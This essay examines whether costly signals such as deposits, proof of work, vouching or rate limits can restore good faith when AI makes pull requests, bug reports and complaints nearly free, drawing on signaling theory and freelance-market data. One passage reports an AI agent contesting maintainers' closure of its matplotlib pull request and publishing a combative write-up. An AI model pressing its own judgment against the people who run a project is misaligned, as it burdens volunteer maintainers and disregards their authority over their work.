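# Can costly signals restore good faith when AI makes contributions and complaints nearly free?

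## Why cheap submissions strain open communities

Many institutions depend on material that strangers send them. Open source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, receive fixes and bug reports. Preprint servers receive scientific papers, and ombudsmen, regulators and small claims courts receive complaints. A *submission* is anything sent this way that somebody must read and judge, and its *review cost* is the time or money the recipient spends judging it.

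Until recently, the sender had to put in a good deal of work too. A working patch or a coherent complaint took an evening or a week to write, so few people wrote one without a reason, and the recipient could treat the effort as a rough sign that the sender was sincere. Economists call this a costly signal. It reveals a hidden trait because people who lack the trait find the action harder or less worth doing. AI now drafts the patch or the complaint in minutes. Can another costly signal replace that effort, and which senders would it keep out?

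### The channels and why they were open

The best documented of these channels is the pull request, a proposal to merge code changes into a project. According to *About pull requests*, a help page from GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a contributor makes a separate copy of the project, edits it and opens the request. Reviewers comment line by line while automated tests run. If all goes well, a maintainer merges the change. Maintainers have the authority to accept changes, and in open source they are very often volunteers. Nobody needs permission to start, and GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that open source projects like this arrangement because newcomers can work without arranging anything in advance. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) notes that pull requests have been open by default for 18 years and describes projects that have begun to close them.

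A bug report contains only a description of a fault: what the user did, what happened, and what should have happened. A maintainer usually has to reproduce the fault before anyone can fix it. Projects take these reports from anyone because users run into failures the developers never see.

A complaint office, such as an ombudsman or a consumer regulator, hears the public's complaints about companies or government departments and decides which to investigate. It has to be open to people with no lawyer and no connections, since they have nowhere else to go.

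In software, strangers contribute little of the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an earlier count in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors to popular GitHub projects but made under 2% of the recorded changes. That code alone would hardly justify accepting submissions from anyone, but some casual contributors stay, and a volunteer project has few other places to find its next maintainers.

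### Good faith as a working practice

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit. Under its guideline *Assume good faith*, editors assume that other people are not deliberately trying to hurt the encyclopedia, even when their actions are harmful. The stated reason is that most people try to help, and that the project would have been doomed from the beginning if they did not. Newcomers get extra patience because they do not yet know the customs and may turn out to be valuable contributors.

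The assumption of good faith applies to people's motives and does not excuse anyone from checking their work. Editors can drop it when there is obvious evidence of bad faith, as with vandalism, and they can criticize any edit as long as they do not attribute it to malice without specific evidence. Under the passage on copyright, editors assume that someone who uploads a picture intended to follow the law. The uploader must still document the picture, and others may delete it if the documentation is wrong.

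Applied to other open channels, *good faith* means reading a stranger's submission on its merits without first asking for proof that the sender is serious. Reviewers therefore spend effort on a submission before knowing whether it deserves any.

Wikipedia's justification for assuming good faith rests on the proportion of contributors who mean well, but a reviewer's workload depends on how many submissions arrive. Suppose a maintainer has five hours a week and a pull request takes half an hour to read properly. The maintainer can read ten a week. If forty arrive, thirty have to wait, even if all forty senders meant well. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open source programs, acknowledges in the company's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that most contributions come in good faith but can still arrive faster than one volunteer can answer them.

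Reviewers also used to have the satisfaction of helping people learn. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) quotes one maintainer who had enjoyed reading flawed first attempts because they showed "a genuine effort to learn", but now felt like an unpaid tester for robots. Another used to see from a patch exactly where its author was confused, and could help. Generated code hides that confusion, so the reviewer can't tell what to explain and no longer has a learner to teach.

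### Drafting became cheap and review did not

In GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026), Wolf describes how effort used to filter contributors to open source projects. The title refers to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. New students arrived there each September and learned its norms, until commercial internet access made the influx permanent. When projects ran on mailing lists, a would-be contributor had to subscribe, learn the culture, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. Wolf says this effort did not guarantee quality but did select for people who had engaged with the project. It also shut people out, and many projects worked hard to lower the barrier. The pull request was one of the tools for doing so. Contributing had therefore been getting easier for years, with general approval, before generative AI removed most of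 the remaining effort.

Academic publishing relied on a similar filter. Reviewers treated clear prose as a sign of clear thinking and a thorough description as a sign of a thorough method. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) considers this harmless while writing well took a lot of effort. Now that AI can produce competent prose on demand, reviewers can't use a manuscript's length or polish to tell good work from bad.

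Even a small change to an open source project can take time to design as well as code. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026), who now runs the drawing-software company tldraw, describes contributing to Excalidraw, an open source drawing tool. Ruiz wanted dots on the ends of arrows, wrote the code and opened a pull request. The next day the maintainers closed it and pointed to their policy of discussing a problema before anyone writes code for it. Ruiz stayed for the discussion, which raised questions that the first version hadn't addressed, such as how a user would pick a different head for each end of the arrow, which parts of the interface could be adapted, and whether new icons were needed. After a few rounds of prototypes everyone agreed on a design, and the maintainers merged Ruiz's second pull request.

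AI would have shortened very little of this. Ruiz expects that the prototypes would have been easier to make and more numerous, and the final code almost a formality. The maintainers would still have had to take part in the discussion.

At tldraw, Ruiz now sees the reverse, with finished code arriving without any discussion. The pull requests looked good and passed their tests, and the team had begun merging some. Then Ruiz noticed that the contributors ignored the project's template, never signed its contributor agreement, and had dozens of other requests open across dozens of other projects. Some of the pull requests were meant to fix bugs that did not exist. Ruiz traced these to his own script, which used AI to turn a hasty note into a full bug report. When the script got the problem wrong, it produced a professional-looking report of an imaginary bug, and a stranger's AI tool then produced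 an equally polished fix without anyone having read the report to check whether it made sense.

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month on GitHub in January 2023 and, by GitHub's count, more than 90 million a month by June 2026, roughly 3.6 times as many. Most of the rise is recent, since the monthly average for 2025 was 43.2 million, according to GitHub's annual *Octoverse* report. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) summarizes the 2026 edition, which put the total for the 12 months to September 30 at 1.3 billion, or about 108 million a month. That average is higher than the June figure, which implies either a very steep rise over the summer or a difference in how GitHub counted. GitHub did say that activity picked up around June.

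These numbers leave out changes that maintainers turned away, and the annual totals generally include private repositories, where colleagues review one another's work. They are a good measure of how fast people and machines now produce code, but only a rough measure of how many outsiders are trying to contribute to open projects.

The effect of such a rise on reviewers is easiest to see inside a single company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the firm's volume of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so the load on each reviewer doubled. AI reviewers filled the gap, with their coverage of pull requests rising from about 19% to about 84%, while the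 share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The proportion of changes that the firm later reversed stayed flat, so the shift caused no damage detectable by that measure. But these developers were paid colleagues working toward one target, and a volunteer project has no such control over its contributors or reviewers.

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common.

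AI can also make review faster. Balter (2026), in *AI made open source fun again*, describes reviving a 15-year-old WordPress plugin with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Reviewing a change took minutes instead of evenings. But Balter chose the tasks and knew what the agents were supposed to be doing, while a maintainer who opens a stranger's pull request must first work out what it is meant to do. Bug reports have the same problem and can need a lot of sifting. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026).

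### Sincerity, authorship and quality

Reducing the number of submissions requires deciding which ones to remove, and people who complain about AI submissions often object to different things. They may object to insincerity, to machine authorship regardless of who submitted the work, or to bad work, such as code that fixes nothing or a complaint with no substance. A *sincere sender* has a real stake in the matter and stands behind what was sent, whether or not AI helped write it. The maintainers' own term, "AI slop", combines machine authorship with poor quality. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) defines it as low-value or low-quality AI-generated content, usually produced fast and in bulk.

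When writing was laborious, it did little harm to confuse work, human authorship and care, because a human had to do the work and anyone who bothered to do it usually cared. Now a submission can easily have one of these without the others.

A tenant whose heating has failed and who writes poor English might ask a chatbot to draft a complaint to the housing ombudsman. The tenant is sincere and the complaint may well be justified, but a filter for machine-written text would reject it because the chatbot wrote every sentence.

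People can also submit careless work without AI. Ruiz admits to once sending the maintainers of a text editor a complete rewrite of their program in another programming language because it seemed like fun, and hopes they never read it. A test for human authorship would have let it through. Ruiz also does not object to AI-written code as such, and tldraw accepts it and expects its staff to use AI tools.

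An AI agent's submission can strain a project even when the code works. In February 2026 an agent called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. The change replaced a slow function with a faster equivalent in three places where the agent had judged the swap safe. The agent's own write-up, *Two Hours of War* (2026), reports that running time fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, a 36% improvement. A maintainer closed the request because the issue was meant for human contributors. The agent objected that nobody had reviewed the code, but the project also wanted the issue to give a newcomer practice. Matplotlib sets some tasks aside for this purpose, and a correct patch from an agent uses one up.

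The reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed did not treat AI authorship alone as grounds for rejection. They wanted a limited scope, a reason tied to the project, tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. Rahman and colleagues call a pull request that offers enough of this "reviewable", which they distinguish from correct. An unfinished change with its gaps clearly described can be much easier to review than a correct one with no explanation.

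Agents can also produce much of what those reviewers ask for, so a tidy description and a passing test no longer show that a person spent hours on a submission. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* notes that agents now write and open pull requests entirely on their own. MacManus describes how the software company Vercel uses one agent to reproduce a bug, another to fix it and a third to review the fix on one of its open source projects. After four weeks, by Vercel's count, the system was writing 25 to 35% of the changes that the project merged. Across GitHub, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when they opened about 110 million. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, adds that the share is a minimum because it counts only the agents that GitHub can detect, and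 that agent-started changes more often touch several files, which can give reviewers more to check.

### Four candidates to replace effort

None of the four main candidates requires anyone to judge a submission's content before letting it in.

- **Proof of work** makes the sender's computer perform a calculation that is slow to do and quick to check before the message goes through.
- **A refundable deposit** is money that the sender posts and gets back unless the recipient judges the submission abusive or worthless. LeadDev reports that the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, resisted the idea when asked about it.
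- **Vouching** admits a newcomer on the word of someone the project already trusts, as in the developer Mitchell Hashimoto's experimental system Vouch.
- **A rate limit** caps how many submissions one person may send in a period or have open at once, so that the sender has to choose which of them is worth a reviewer's time.

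## When effort separates sincere senders from the rest, in theory

Whether any of these could replace effort depends on why effort worked. Economists usually explain that with a model of hiring from the 1970s. Under that model, placing a burden on senders helps only if it deters the people a recipient would rather not hear from more than it deters everyone else.

### Spence's model of hiring

An employer can't see in advance how productive an applicant will be. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket for this reason. The employer does see some facts about each applicant. A few of these, such as education, are things the applicant can acquire by spending money or time or by putting up with something unpleasant, and Spence called them signals.

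In Spence's example, some applicants produce 1 unit of value for the employer and the rest produce 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 1/2. For simplicity, education makes nobody better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. Nobody gains by getting more than y*, or some but less than y*, so each applicant chooses either y* or none. A less productive applicant who gets y* ends up with 2 − y*, which is worse than 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive applicant ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is better than 1 if y* is below 2. So if y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants get the education, and the employer can correctly tell the two groups apart.

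Economists call this a *separating* outcome, because different kinds of people behave differently and the employer can tell them apart. In a *pooling* outcome, everyone behaves alike, so the employer can't distinguish them. Separation here depends on an assumption Spence called critical, that the signal costs productive people less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the employer's offer the same way.

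Successful sorting can leave every applicant worse off. If the two groups are the same size and nobody gets an education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Once the employer sorts by education, the less productive get 1, and the more productive also end up with less than 1.5 after paying for their schooling. Raising the education requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 increases what they pay without improving the sorting at all.

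Spence also found that a requirement can last for years even though it gives the employer no information. Suppose education costs both groups the same, and the employer assumes that anyone without it is unproductive. If the required level is low enough, everyone gets the education to avoid being judged unproductive. A pull request template that every sender's AI fills in could end up the same way. Maintainers ignore blank templates, so everyone submits a completed one, and the maintainers learn nothing from it.

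### The same argument for submissions

For submissions, let b be what a sender gains from being read, c the cost to the sender of each hour of effort, and e the number of hours the recipient in effect requires. The sender goes ahead if the benefit covers the cost, so that b ≥ ce, or equivalently e ≤ b/c. The ratio b/c is therefore the most effort a given sender will put up with. A requirement separates the two kinds of sender when

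b/c (insincere) < e ≤ b/c (sincere).

In Spence's example both groups stood to gain the same raise of 1, so only the difference in their costs could separate them. With submissions, the gain can differ too. A tenant badly wants the heating back on, while somebody who sends fifty pull requests to fill up a profile gains little from any one of them. *Communication and Common Interest*, a study of signaling in evolution, describes the same two routes to honesty as "differential expense to liars or differential benefits to the honest".

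Suppose being read is worth 100 to a sincere sender and 20 to an insincere one, and each hour of effort reduces that benefit by 10 for the sincere sender and 20 for the insincere one. This difference in effort is plausible for a bug report, since someone who has run into the bug already has the conditions that trigger it on their own machine. The sincere sender will work for up to 10 hours and the insincere sender for at most 1, so requiring more than 1 hour but no more than 10 separates them.

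The table counts effort in units, each being the amount of work that used to take an hour. Suppose AI cuts the cost of producing a unit to 0.5 for both sincere and insincere senders. Then suppose the insincere senders stop checking what the AI wrote, which lowers their cost to 0.05.

| | Most a sincere sender will do | Most an insincere sender will do | Requirements that separate |
|---|---|---|---|
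| Everyone works by hand | 100/10 = 10 | 20/20 = 1 | Above 1, up to 10 |
| Everyone uses AI | 100/0.5 = 200 | 20/0.5 = 40 | Above 40, up to 200 |
| Everyone uses AI, and the insincere skip checking | 100/0.5 = 200 | 20/0.05 = 400 | None |

The filter can survive a large drop in the effort that work takes. In the middle row, each unit takes the sincere a twentieth of the effort it used to and the insincere a fortieth. A requirement of 50 or 100 units still separates them, because being read is worth five times as much to the sincere. The filter fails in the last row because the insincere now need only a tenth as much effort as the sincere. A fivefold gap in benefits can make up for the insincere's advantage in effort only if that advantage is less than fivefold, so with these numbers, separation becomes impossible once their effort per unit is 0.1 or less.

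Sincere senders spend more effort in that row because they check their work. When people wrote by hand, they did much of the checking as they wrote. Now checking is a separate job, and a sender who doesn't care whether the submission is right can avoid most of the remaining effort by skipping it.

In the middle row, the filter still works, but proving sincerity costs a sincere sender twice as much. By hand, a requirement of just over 1 hour was enough, at a cost of about 10. With AI, each unit of work costs one-twentieth as much, but the recipient has to ask for just over 40 units, at a cost of about 20. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, gets a similar result from a model that includes the companies selling the AI.

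The recipient also has to look at those 40 units. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models this problem for scientific journals. Researchers in the model know how good their own work is and choose its scope, roughly how large and ambitious the project looks. The editor sees only the scope and uses it to decide how closely to review the work. Large projects used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate, so scope helped the editor identify the stronger researchers. As projects become easier to produce, the editor has to demand ever larger scope to keep imitators out, and reviewers have to check all of it. Keeping the two groups equally far apart eventually takes more reviewer time than any finite supply can provide.

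That result counts against any replacement that requires more material, such as longer descriptions or extra tests. Proof of work and deposits avoid this problem because a machine can instantly verify that the sender has done the work or paid the deposit, but they still have to satisfy the inequality.

Real sincere senders differ from one another, unlike the identical ones considered so far. For someone writing in a second language, or fitting the job around two others, an hour of effort might cost 50, and that person gives up after 2 hours. Someone who has spotted a typo in the documentation might gain only 15 from having it fixed, and at a cost of 10 an hour won't work for more than an hour and a half. A requirement of 3 hours is well within the range in the first row, but it excludes both of them. Setting the bar higher than necessary doesn't improve the sorting, so the recipient would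 like to set it just above what insincere senders will tolerate. But nobody knows exactly where that is, and requirements often can't be adjusted finely. In Spence's example, if people could buy only 1 or 3 units of education, no bar would work, because 1 is too little to deter unproductive people and 3 is too much for productive ones.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, examine what happens when this variation becomes very large. In their model of hiring, applicants differ in how easily they can produce impressive materials, and this ability is unrelated to how good they would be at the job. As the differences grow, the employer's best policy approaches ignoring the materials and hiring on credentials and work history alone. Requiring the materials anyway can burden applicants heavily while hardly changing who gets hired. Switching to track records hurts applicants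 who don't have one. To help them, Qian and Yu propose accepting people with strong records directly and giving some of the rest the option to submit materials, which would be judged against a demanding standard.

### Effort as a price, or as evidence of understanding

The old filter may have worked for at least two other reasons. Effort may simply have kept the numbers down by deterring some senders, or it may have been direct evidence that the sender understood the problem.

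The classic work on using hassle to screen applicants comes from research on welfare programs. Officials often can't observe who needs help most, but they can make everyone go through tedious procedures to get it. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such hassles *ordeals*. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to one applicant and 10 to another. An ordeal that takes 11 units from each drives away the applicant who would gain 10 and keeps the one who would gain 100. The burden is equal and only the difference in benefit separates the applicants, which is the reverse of Spence's example. Zeckhauser's later paper on health care, *Strategic Sorting*, presents ordeals, most commonly waiting, as a way to ration without quotas or prices.

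Nichols and Zeckhauser add that an ordeal is better at separating the intended people from impostors if it also burdens impostors more, and that some ordeals barely burden the intended people. They discuss a girl with viral encephalitis. Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people on low incomes, would cover her treatment only if she stayed in the hospital, although she preferred to be at home and home care was cheaper. President Reagan had the requirement waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser don't object to the waiver, but they argue that such a rule may make sense on average, because most people who are very ill want to be in the hospital anyway. The rule doesn't burden them, and it discourages people with less need. The equivalent for a bug report would be asking which version of the program failed and what the user was doing at the time, which anyone who actually encountered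 the bug could easily answer.

The girl's case also shows that a rule can work well on average yet treat a particular person badly. One question in a symposium on the ethics of economic ordeals is whether some burdens, such as humiliation, are wrong however well they sort people. That worry is stronger for complaint offices, where people are entitled to a hearing, than for open source projects, which don't owe anyone a merge. Ordeals that take time may seem fairer than ones that take money, because everyone has the same number of hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output in high-stakes fields, accepts this but points out that an hour is not worth the same to everyone, that such burdens tend to fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, and that richer senders can hire someone to wait for them.

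The simplest explanation of how effort helps is that it reduces the number of requests, without sorting sincere senders from the rest. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, assume that people file a request when they expect it to be worth more than the trouble of filing. They mention vexatious litigants, who file large numbers of meritless court claims that they are individually entitled to file. The trouble and expense of filing have kept such people rare enough for courts to deal with them case by case. Courts can do this even if the effort of filing reveals nothing about the claimants, as long as it keeps the total manageable.

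The explanation based on understanding also has a parallel in education. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set Spence's model beside an older one in which schooling makes people more productive. Effort on a submission can likewise teach the contributor. Someone who spent a week inside a project's code came out knowing the code, and the finished patch was partly a record of what they had learned. In *When trusted signals collapse*, Stafford similarly says that a good freelance job pitch showed that the writer had understood the task and what it would involve. On this view the effort itself was incidental, and an expert who wrote the patch in five minutes gave just as much evidence of understanding as a beginner who struggled with it for a week.

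Each of the three explanations calls for a different replacement for effort. If effort was a price, any cost high enough to reduce the number of submissions can replace it, even one that falls equally on everybody. If effort was a signal, the cost must be differential, meaning heavier for insincere senders relative to what they stand to gain. If effort was evidence of understanding, no cost can replace it, and the recipient needs fresh evidence, such as the sender's answers to questions about the change or, in Vaccari's example, a supervised trial in which AI is less of a substitute.

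They also differ on what harm AI should have caused. If effort mattered because it limited how much people submitted, the harm should come from volume and be worst where volume rose most. If effort was a signal, polish should have become a worse guide to quality, even in channels that get no more submissions than before. If it was evidence of understanding, recipients should be seeing correct work from people who can't explain it.

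Actual channels tend to show several of these at once. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose 42% after ChatGPT's release. It also relays a proposal that the extra volume adds to the strain on review, as does the fact that polish is now a weaker guide to quality. A journal facing both can't easily tell which did the harm.

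Achim's model isolates the effect of lost information by fixing the number of researchers, so there is no flood of new authors. As papers become easier to produce, the amount of verified knowledge still eventually stops growing and may fall, even though the editor responds as well as anyone could. If the editor could observe quality directly, the same technology would do no harm and might help. The loss therefore comes entirely from what the editor can no longer infer about quality. This proves that lost information could be enough to cause trouble, but not that it did so at any particular journal.

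The mix of qualities that effort signals probably differs by channel. A complaint about a broken boiler can be worth investigating even if the tenant doesn't understand housing law, so understanding can't have been the main thing an ombudsman inferred from effort. Understanding mattered much more to maintainers, since someone who has paid a deposit but never read the patch can't answer questions about it or maintain the code later.

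### When it pays to read a stranger

Recipients, like senders, have a choice, because nobody can make a volunteer read anything. If p is the share of strangers' submissions that are worthwhile, V the value of a worthwhile one and k the effort of reviewing any submission, reading a stranger's submission is worth the effort on average as long as pV is at least k.

Suppose a maintainer needs half an hour to read a pull request, and a worthwhile one saves the project five hours of work. Reading them is worth the time if at least one in ten is worthwhile. If 50 arrive in a month and 10 are good, the share is 20%, so the maintainer should read them all. If AI then adds 150 bad ones, the share drops to 5%, and each half hour of reading saves an average of only 15 minutes. A sensible maintainer stops reading, and the 10 sincere contributors are ignored even though they did nothing differently.

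Suppose a fee or hassle cuts those 200 submissions to 50 but deters good and bad ones in equal proportion. The maintainer's queue is back to its old length, but the share of good submissions is still 5%, so reading them still isn't worthwhile. The shorter queue helps a recipient who would gladly read everything but has run out of time, but not one who has concluded that strangers aren't worth the time. Restoring that second recipient's good faith requires raising p, which happens only if the fee or hassle deters a larger fraction of the bad submissions than of the good.

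Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses the same threshold and adds a third choice. Readers of a scientific paper can ignore it, check it, or trust it without checking. Checking beats ignoring if the author's chance of being right, times the value of a right result, exceeds the value of the attention that checking takes. It beats trusting if the chance of being wrong, times the damage from a wrong result, exceeds that same value. Readers have a fixed amount of attention, so as writing gets easier and papers multiply, more papers compete for it and it becomes more valuable. The range of authors worth checking then shrinks from both ends, as readers ignore unknown authors and trust famous ones without checking.

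In Kuhle's model, when writing takes no effort, readers judge authors by reputation alone. If a wrong result does twice as much damage as a right one does good, they believe any author who is right at least two times in three and ignore everybody else. As evidence that referees already lean this way, Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and others that used a paper with two authors. When the paper listed only the prominent author, a Nobel laureate, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only the junior author. In the model, the pressure on unknown authors reverses if AI reduces the effort of checking faster than it reduces the effort of writing.

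A recipient who gives up on strangers may also stay wrong about them. The employer in Spence's model updates its beliefs about applicants by hiring some and seeing how they turn out. If its terms drive a whole group away, it gets no new evidence about that group and keeps its belief, whether or not the belief is true. Similarly, a project that stops accepting outside contributions because only 5% were good won't notice if the share recovers to 30%.

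Spence shows that something similar can happen to people who do apply. If the employer can see a fixed trait, such as sex, two groups with identical abilities can end up facing different education requirements, say 1.1 units for men and 1.9 for women. Each requirement sorts its own group correctly, so nothing the employer observes reveals the unfairness. Maintainers who learn to demand more of new accounts could be unfair in the same way and have no reason to notice.

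Tired reviewers can make things worse by changing b. An insincere sender's expected gain from a submission depends partly on the chance that a bad one gets past the reviewer, and hurried reviewers let more through. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, model such a loop for journals. Authors normally reveal something about what they think of a paper by where they send it, since there is little point in sending weak work to a demanding journal. In Achim's summary, extra submissions strain review and make it less accurate, which encourages more submissions. In the worked example, the insincere sender's 20 rises just as submitting takes less effort.

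### Peacocks, sparrows and penalties

Biologists have debated a very similar problem since 1975, with a more hopeful result. A peahen benefits from choosing a male with good genes, but every male benefits from appearing to have them. Amotz Zahavi proposed that the peacock's tail is believable because it is a burden that only a healthy bird can grow and drag around. This became known as the handicap principle. In 1990 Alan Grafen gave it a mathematical form in which a given display is less of a burden for better males, much as in Spence's model a signal is less of a burden for productive applicants. In other models, such as H. C. J. Godfray's of chicks begging for food, signaling takes the same effort for every sender, and the signals are believable because the hungriest have the most to gain, as in an ordeal.

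Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, showed that honest signals don't have to be wasteful, although many biologists had concluded that they do. Their simplest illustration is a world where advertising your true quality or anything below it costs nothing, and advertising more than your true quality is fatal. Everybody in that world tells the truth at no cost. The cost of deviating from the truth keeps senders honest, so the cost of the honest signal can be as close to zero as you like. They also showed that the penalty doesn't have to be so extreme, provided the cost rises steeply enough just beyond the truth.

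Male house sparrows may be a real example, though Lachmann and colleagues note that biologists dispute it. A sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights, and a few dark feathers take almost no energy to grow. Other sparrows attack birds that fight worse than their bibs indicate. They can do this because fighting ability is easy to check, at worst by starting a fight. A peahen can't check the quality of a male's genes until it shows in the health of his offspring, when it is too late for her to act on it. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals to be costly only where the two sides want different things and the receiver can't verify the claim.

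Later work has mostly gone further in this direction. *Why Are No Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, a commentary, argues that the handicap principle misled a generation of biologists into measuring the costs honest signalers bear, which is uninformative, instead of how costs and benefits change with the signal. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports experiments with human participants that tested whether costs to high-quality senders can establish honesty by themselves or whether honesty needs trade-offs that differ between high- and low-quality senders. As its title states, the paper concludes that trade-offs maintain honesty, and Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) conclude the same in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*.

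This is good news for open channels, which relied on effort as a signal that, like a peacock's tail, was hard to produce. Lachmann and colleagues point out that such signals tend to stop working over time. Senders have every reason to find easier ways to produce them, and enough of these innovations can bring down the whole system. AI is one such innovation. Penalties hold up better because the receiver sets them, and a sender can't reduce them by getting better at producing the signal.

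A project could therefore ask almost nothing of people who want to contribute and penalize false claims. Suppose contributors have to state that they ran the tests and reproduced the bug, which an honest contributor can do in one line. The insincere sender from the worked example gains 20 from being read, so if maintainers catch half of the false statements, the penalty has to exceed 40 to deter that sender. If maintainers also wrongly penalize one honest contributor in twenty, an honest contributor loses a little over 2 on average from a penalty just above 40, against a benefit of 100.

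Those wrongful penalties are the weak point. Lachmann and colleagues found that when receivers sometimes misread honest signals, honest senders are penalized after all, and a steep penalty makes each misreading more harmful. A beginner who sincerely believes a patch works can be misread this way, as can a sincere sender whose ordinary prose looks machine-written to a suspicious reviewer. The penalty works best when it attaches to a claim that a reviewer can check quickly and accurately, such as "I ran the tests." A sentence like "My landlord has ignored me since March" is often harder to verify, and an ombudsman who punished complainants whenever the evidence fell short would deter many people with real grievances.

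A penalty also has to reach the person it is meant for. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to fall back on costly signals in one-time dealings and wherever the gain from lying exceeds the likely punishment. Both conditions often hold among strangers on the internet. Banning an account does little to deter someone who can open another in a minute or who runs hundreds at once (a Sybil attack). Unlike a regular contributor with a good reputation, a newcomer has nothing to lose unless the project first takes a deposit or asks someone with a reputation to risk it on the newcomer's behalf.

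## Job-market tests of written effort and paid signals

Data from freelance hiring sites show a signal of effort losing its meaning and a paid signal working, both of which are hard to observe elsewhere. An employer posts a small job, dozens of strangers apply, and the employer has to decide which of them to take seriously. The site records how long applicants spent writing, who got the job and how it turned out, whereas a maintainer can't see how long a contributor spent on a patch.

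### What ninety seconds of writing told employers

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the internal records of Freelancer.com, one of the largest of these sites. Their sample covers 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. Each application consists of a bid (the worker's asking price) and a short written proposal. They split the sample at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

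To measure how closely a proposal addressed the job, the researchers had a language model grade it on nine questions, each worth up to two points. Five were about attention to the job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood how complicated the task was. Four were about general qualities, such as correct English and relevant experience. Attention to the job counted double, and applicants got no points for it if they had pasted almost the same text into another application. The scale ran from 0 to 18. In a check on a small sample, the model disagreed with human readers no more than they disagreed with one another.

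The study measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and submission of the application. Before ChatGPT, the average was 1.47 minutes, and half of the applications took 42 seconds or less.

Employers still valued tailoring. Among the applications they had probably looked at, one standard deviation more tailoring (about three points on the scale) helped an applicant as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when the average bid was $149. The four general qualities, including correct English, made no statistically significant difference.

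Employers also had good reason to value tailored proposals. The same worker's proposals were more tailored when they took longer to write, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. When Galdin and Silbert controlled for time spent, tailoring predicted ratings 41% less strongly, so a good part of its predictive value came from reflecting effort that employers couldn't see.

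A minute and a half of writing could distinguish applicants partly because they had to spend it again for every job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), using another sample from the same site, found that employers chose about one application in 170. At 1.47 minutes each, that comes to roughly four hours of writing for every job won, while somebody who pastes the same text everywhere can get through 170 applications in well under an hour. The four hours is only a rough figure because the two samples cover different kinds of jobs, but it suggests that a filter can require very little effort per application if people have to pass through it every time.

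### After the writing tools arrived

In April 2023 Freelancer.com added a button that wrote a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. In Galdin and Silbert's sample, proposals from this tool scored 11.88 on average for tailoring, compared with 5.16 for proposals from before ChatGPT. The link between effort and tailoring also reversed, so that the longer a worker spent on a proposal with the tool, the lower it scored, even among proposals by the same worker. Perhaps the drafts already scored so well that editing was more likely to lower the score than raise it.

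Employers responded by valuing tailoring less. By the spring of 2024, one standard deviation more tailoring was worth $14.85 to them, 42% less than before. They were right to discount it, since tailoring no longer predicted five-star ratings. Time spent still predicted them almost as strongly as before, but employers could no longer infer it from the proposal.

Proposals' scores varied more than they used to. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference.

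The number of applications per job also rose, from 29 to 63, so employers had more to read while learning less from it. Volume alone doesn't explain the drop to $14.85, because that figure comes from comparing applications for the same job that the employer had probably looked at. The drop is therefore fairly direct evidence that effort had worked as a signal, as well as limiting the number of applications.

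Cui and colleagues examined the tool's arrival more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs in 2023. They used a simpler measure of tailoring, the overlap in distinctive words between a cover letter and the job post. Only workers on certain paid membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare them with workers who lacked access. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access, which narrowed the gap between them and the careful writers.

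An employer who likes an application usually starts a private chat with the worker, which Cui and colleagues count as a callback. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the tool came out. It weakened by 70% for letters from the tool and by 36% for all other letters. Some of the other letters may have come from ChatGPT, which the site can't detect. The rest came from people who put in the same effort as before but now got less credit for it. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring by 51%, compared with about 29% for newcomers.

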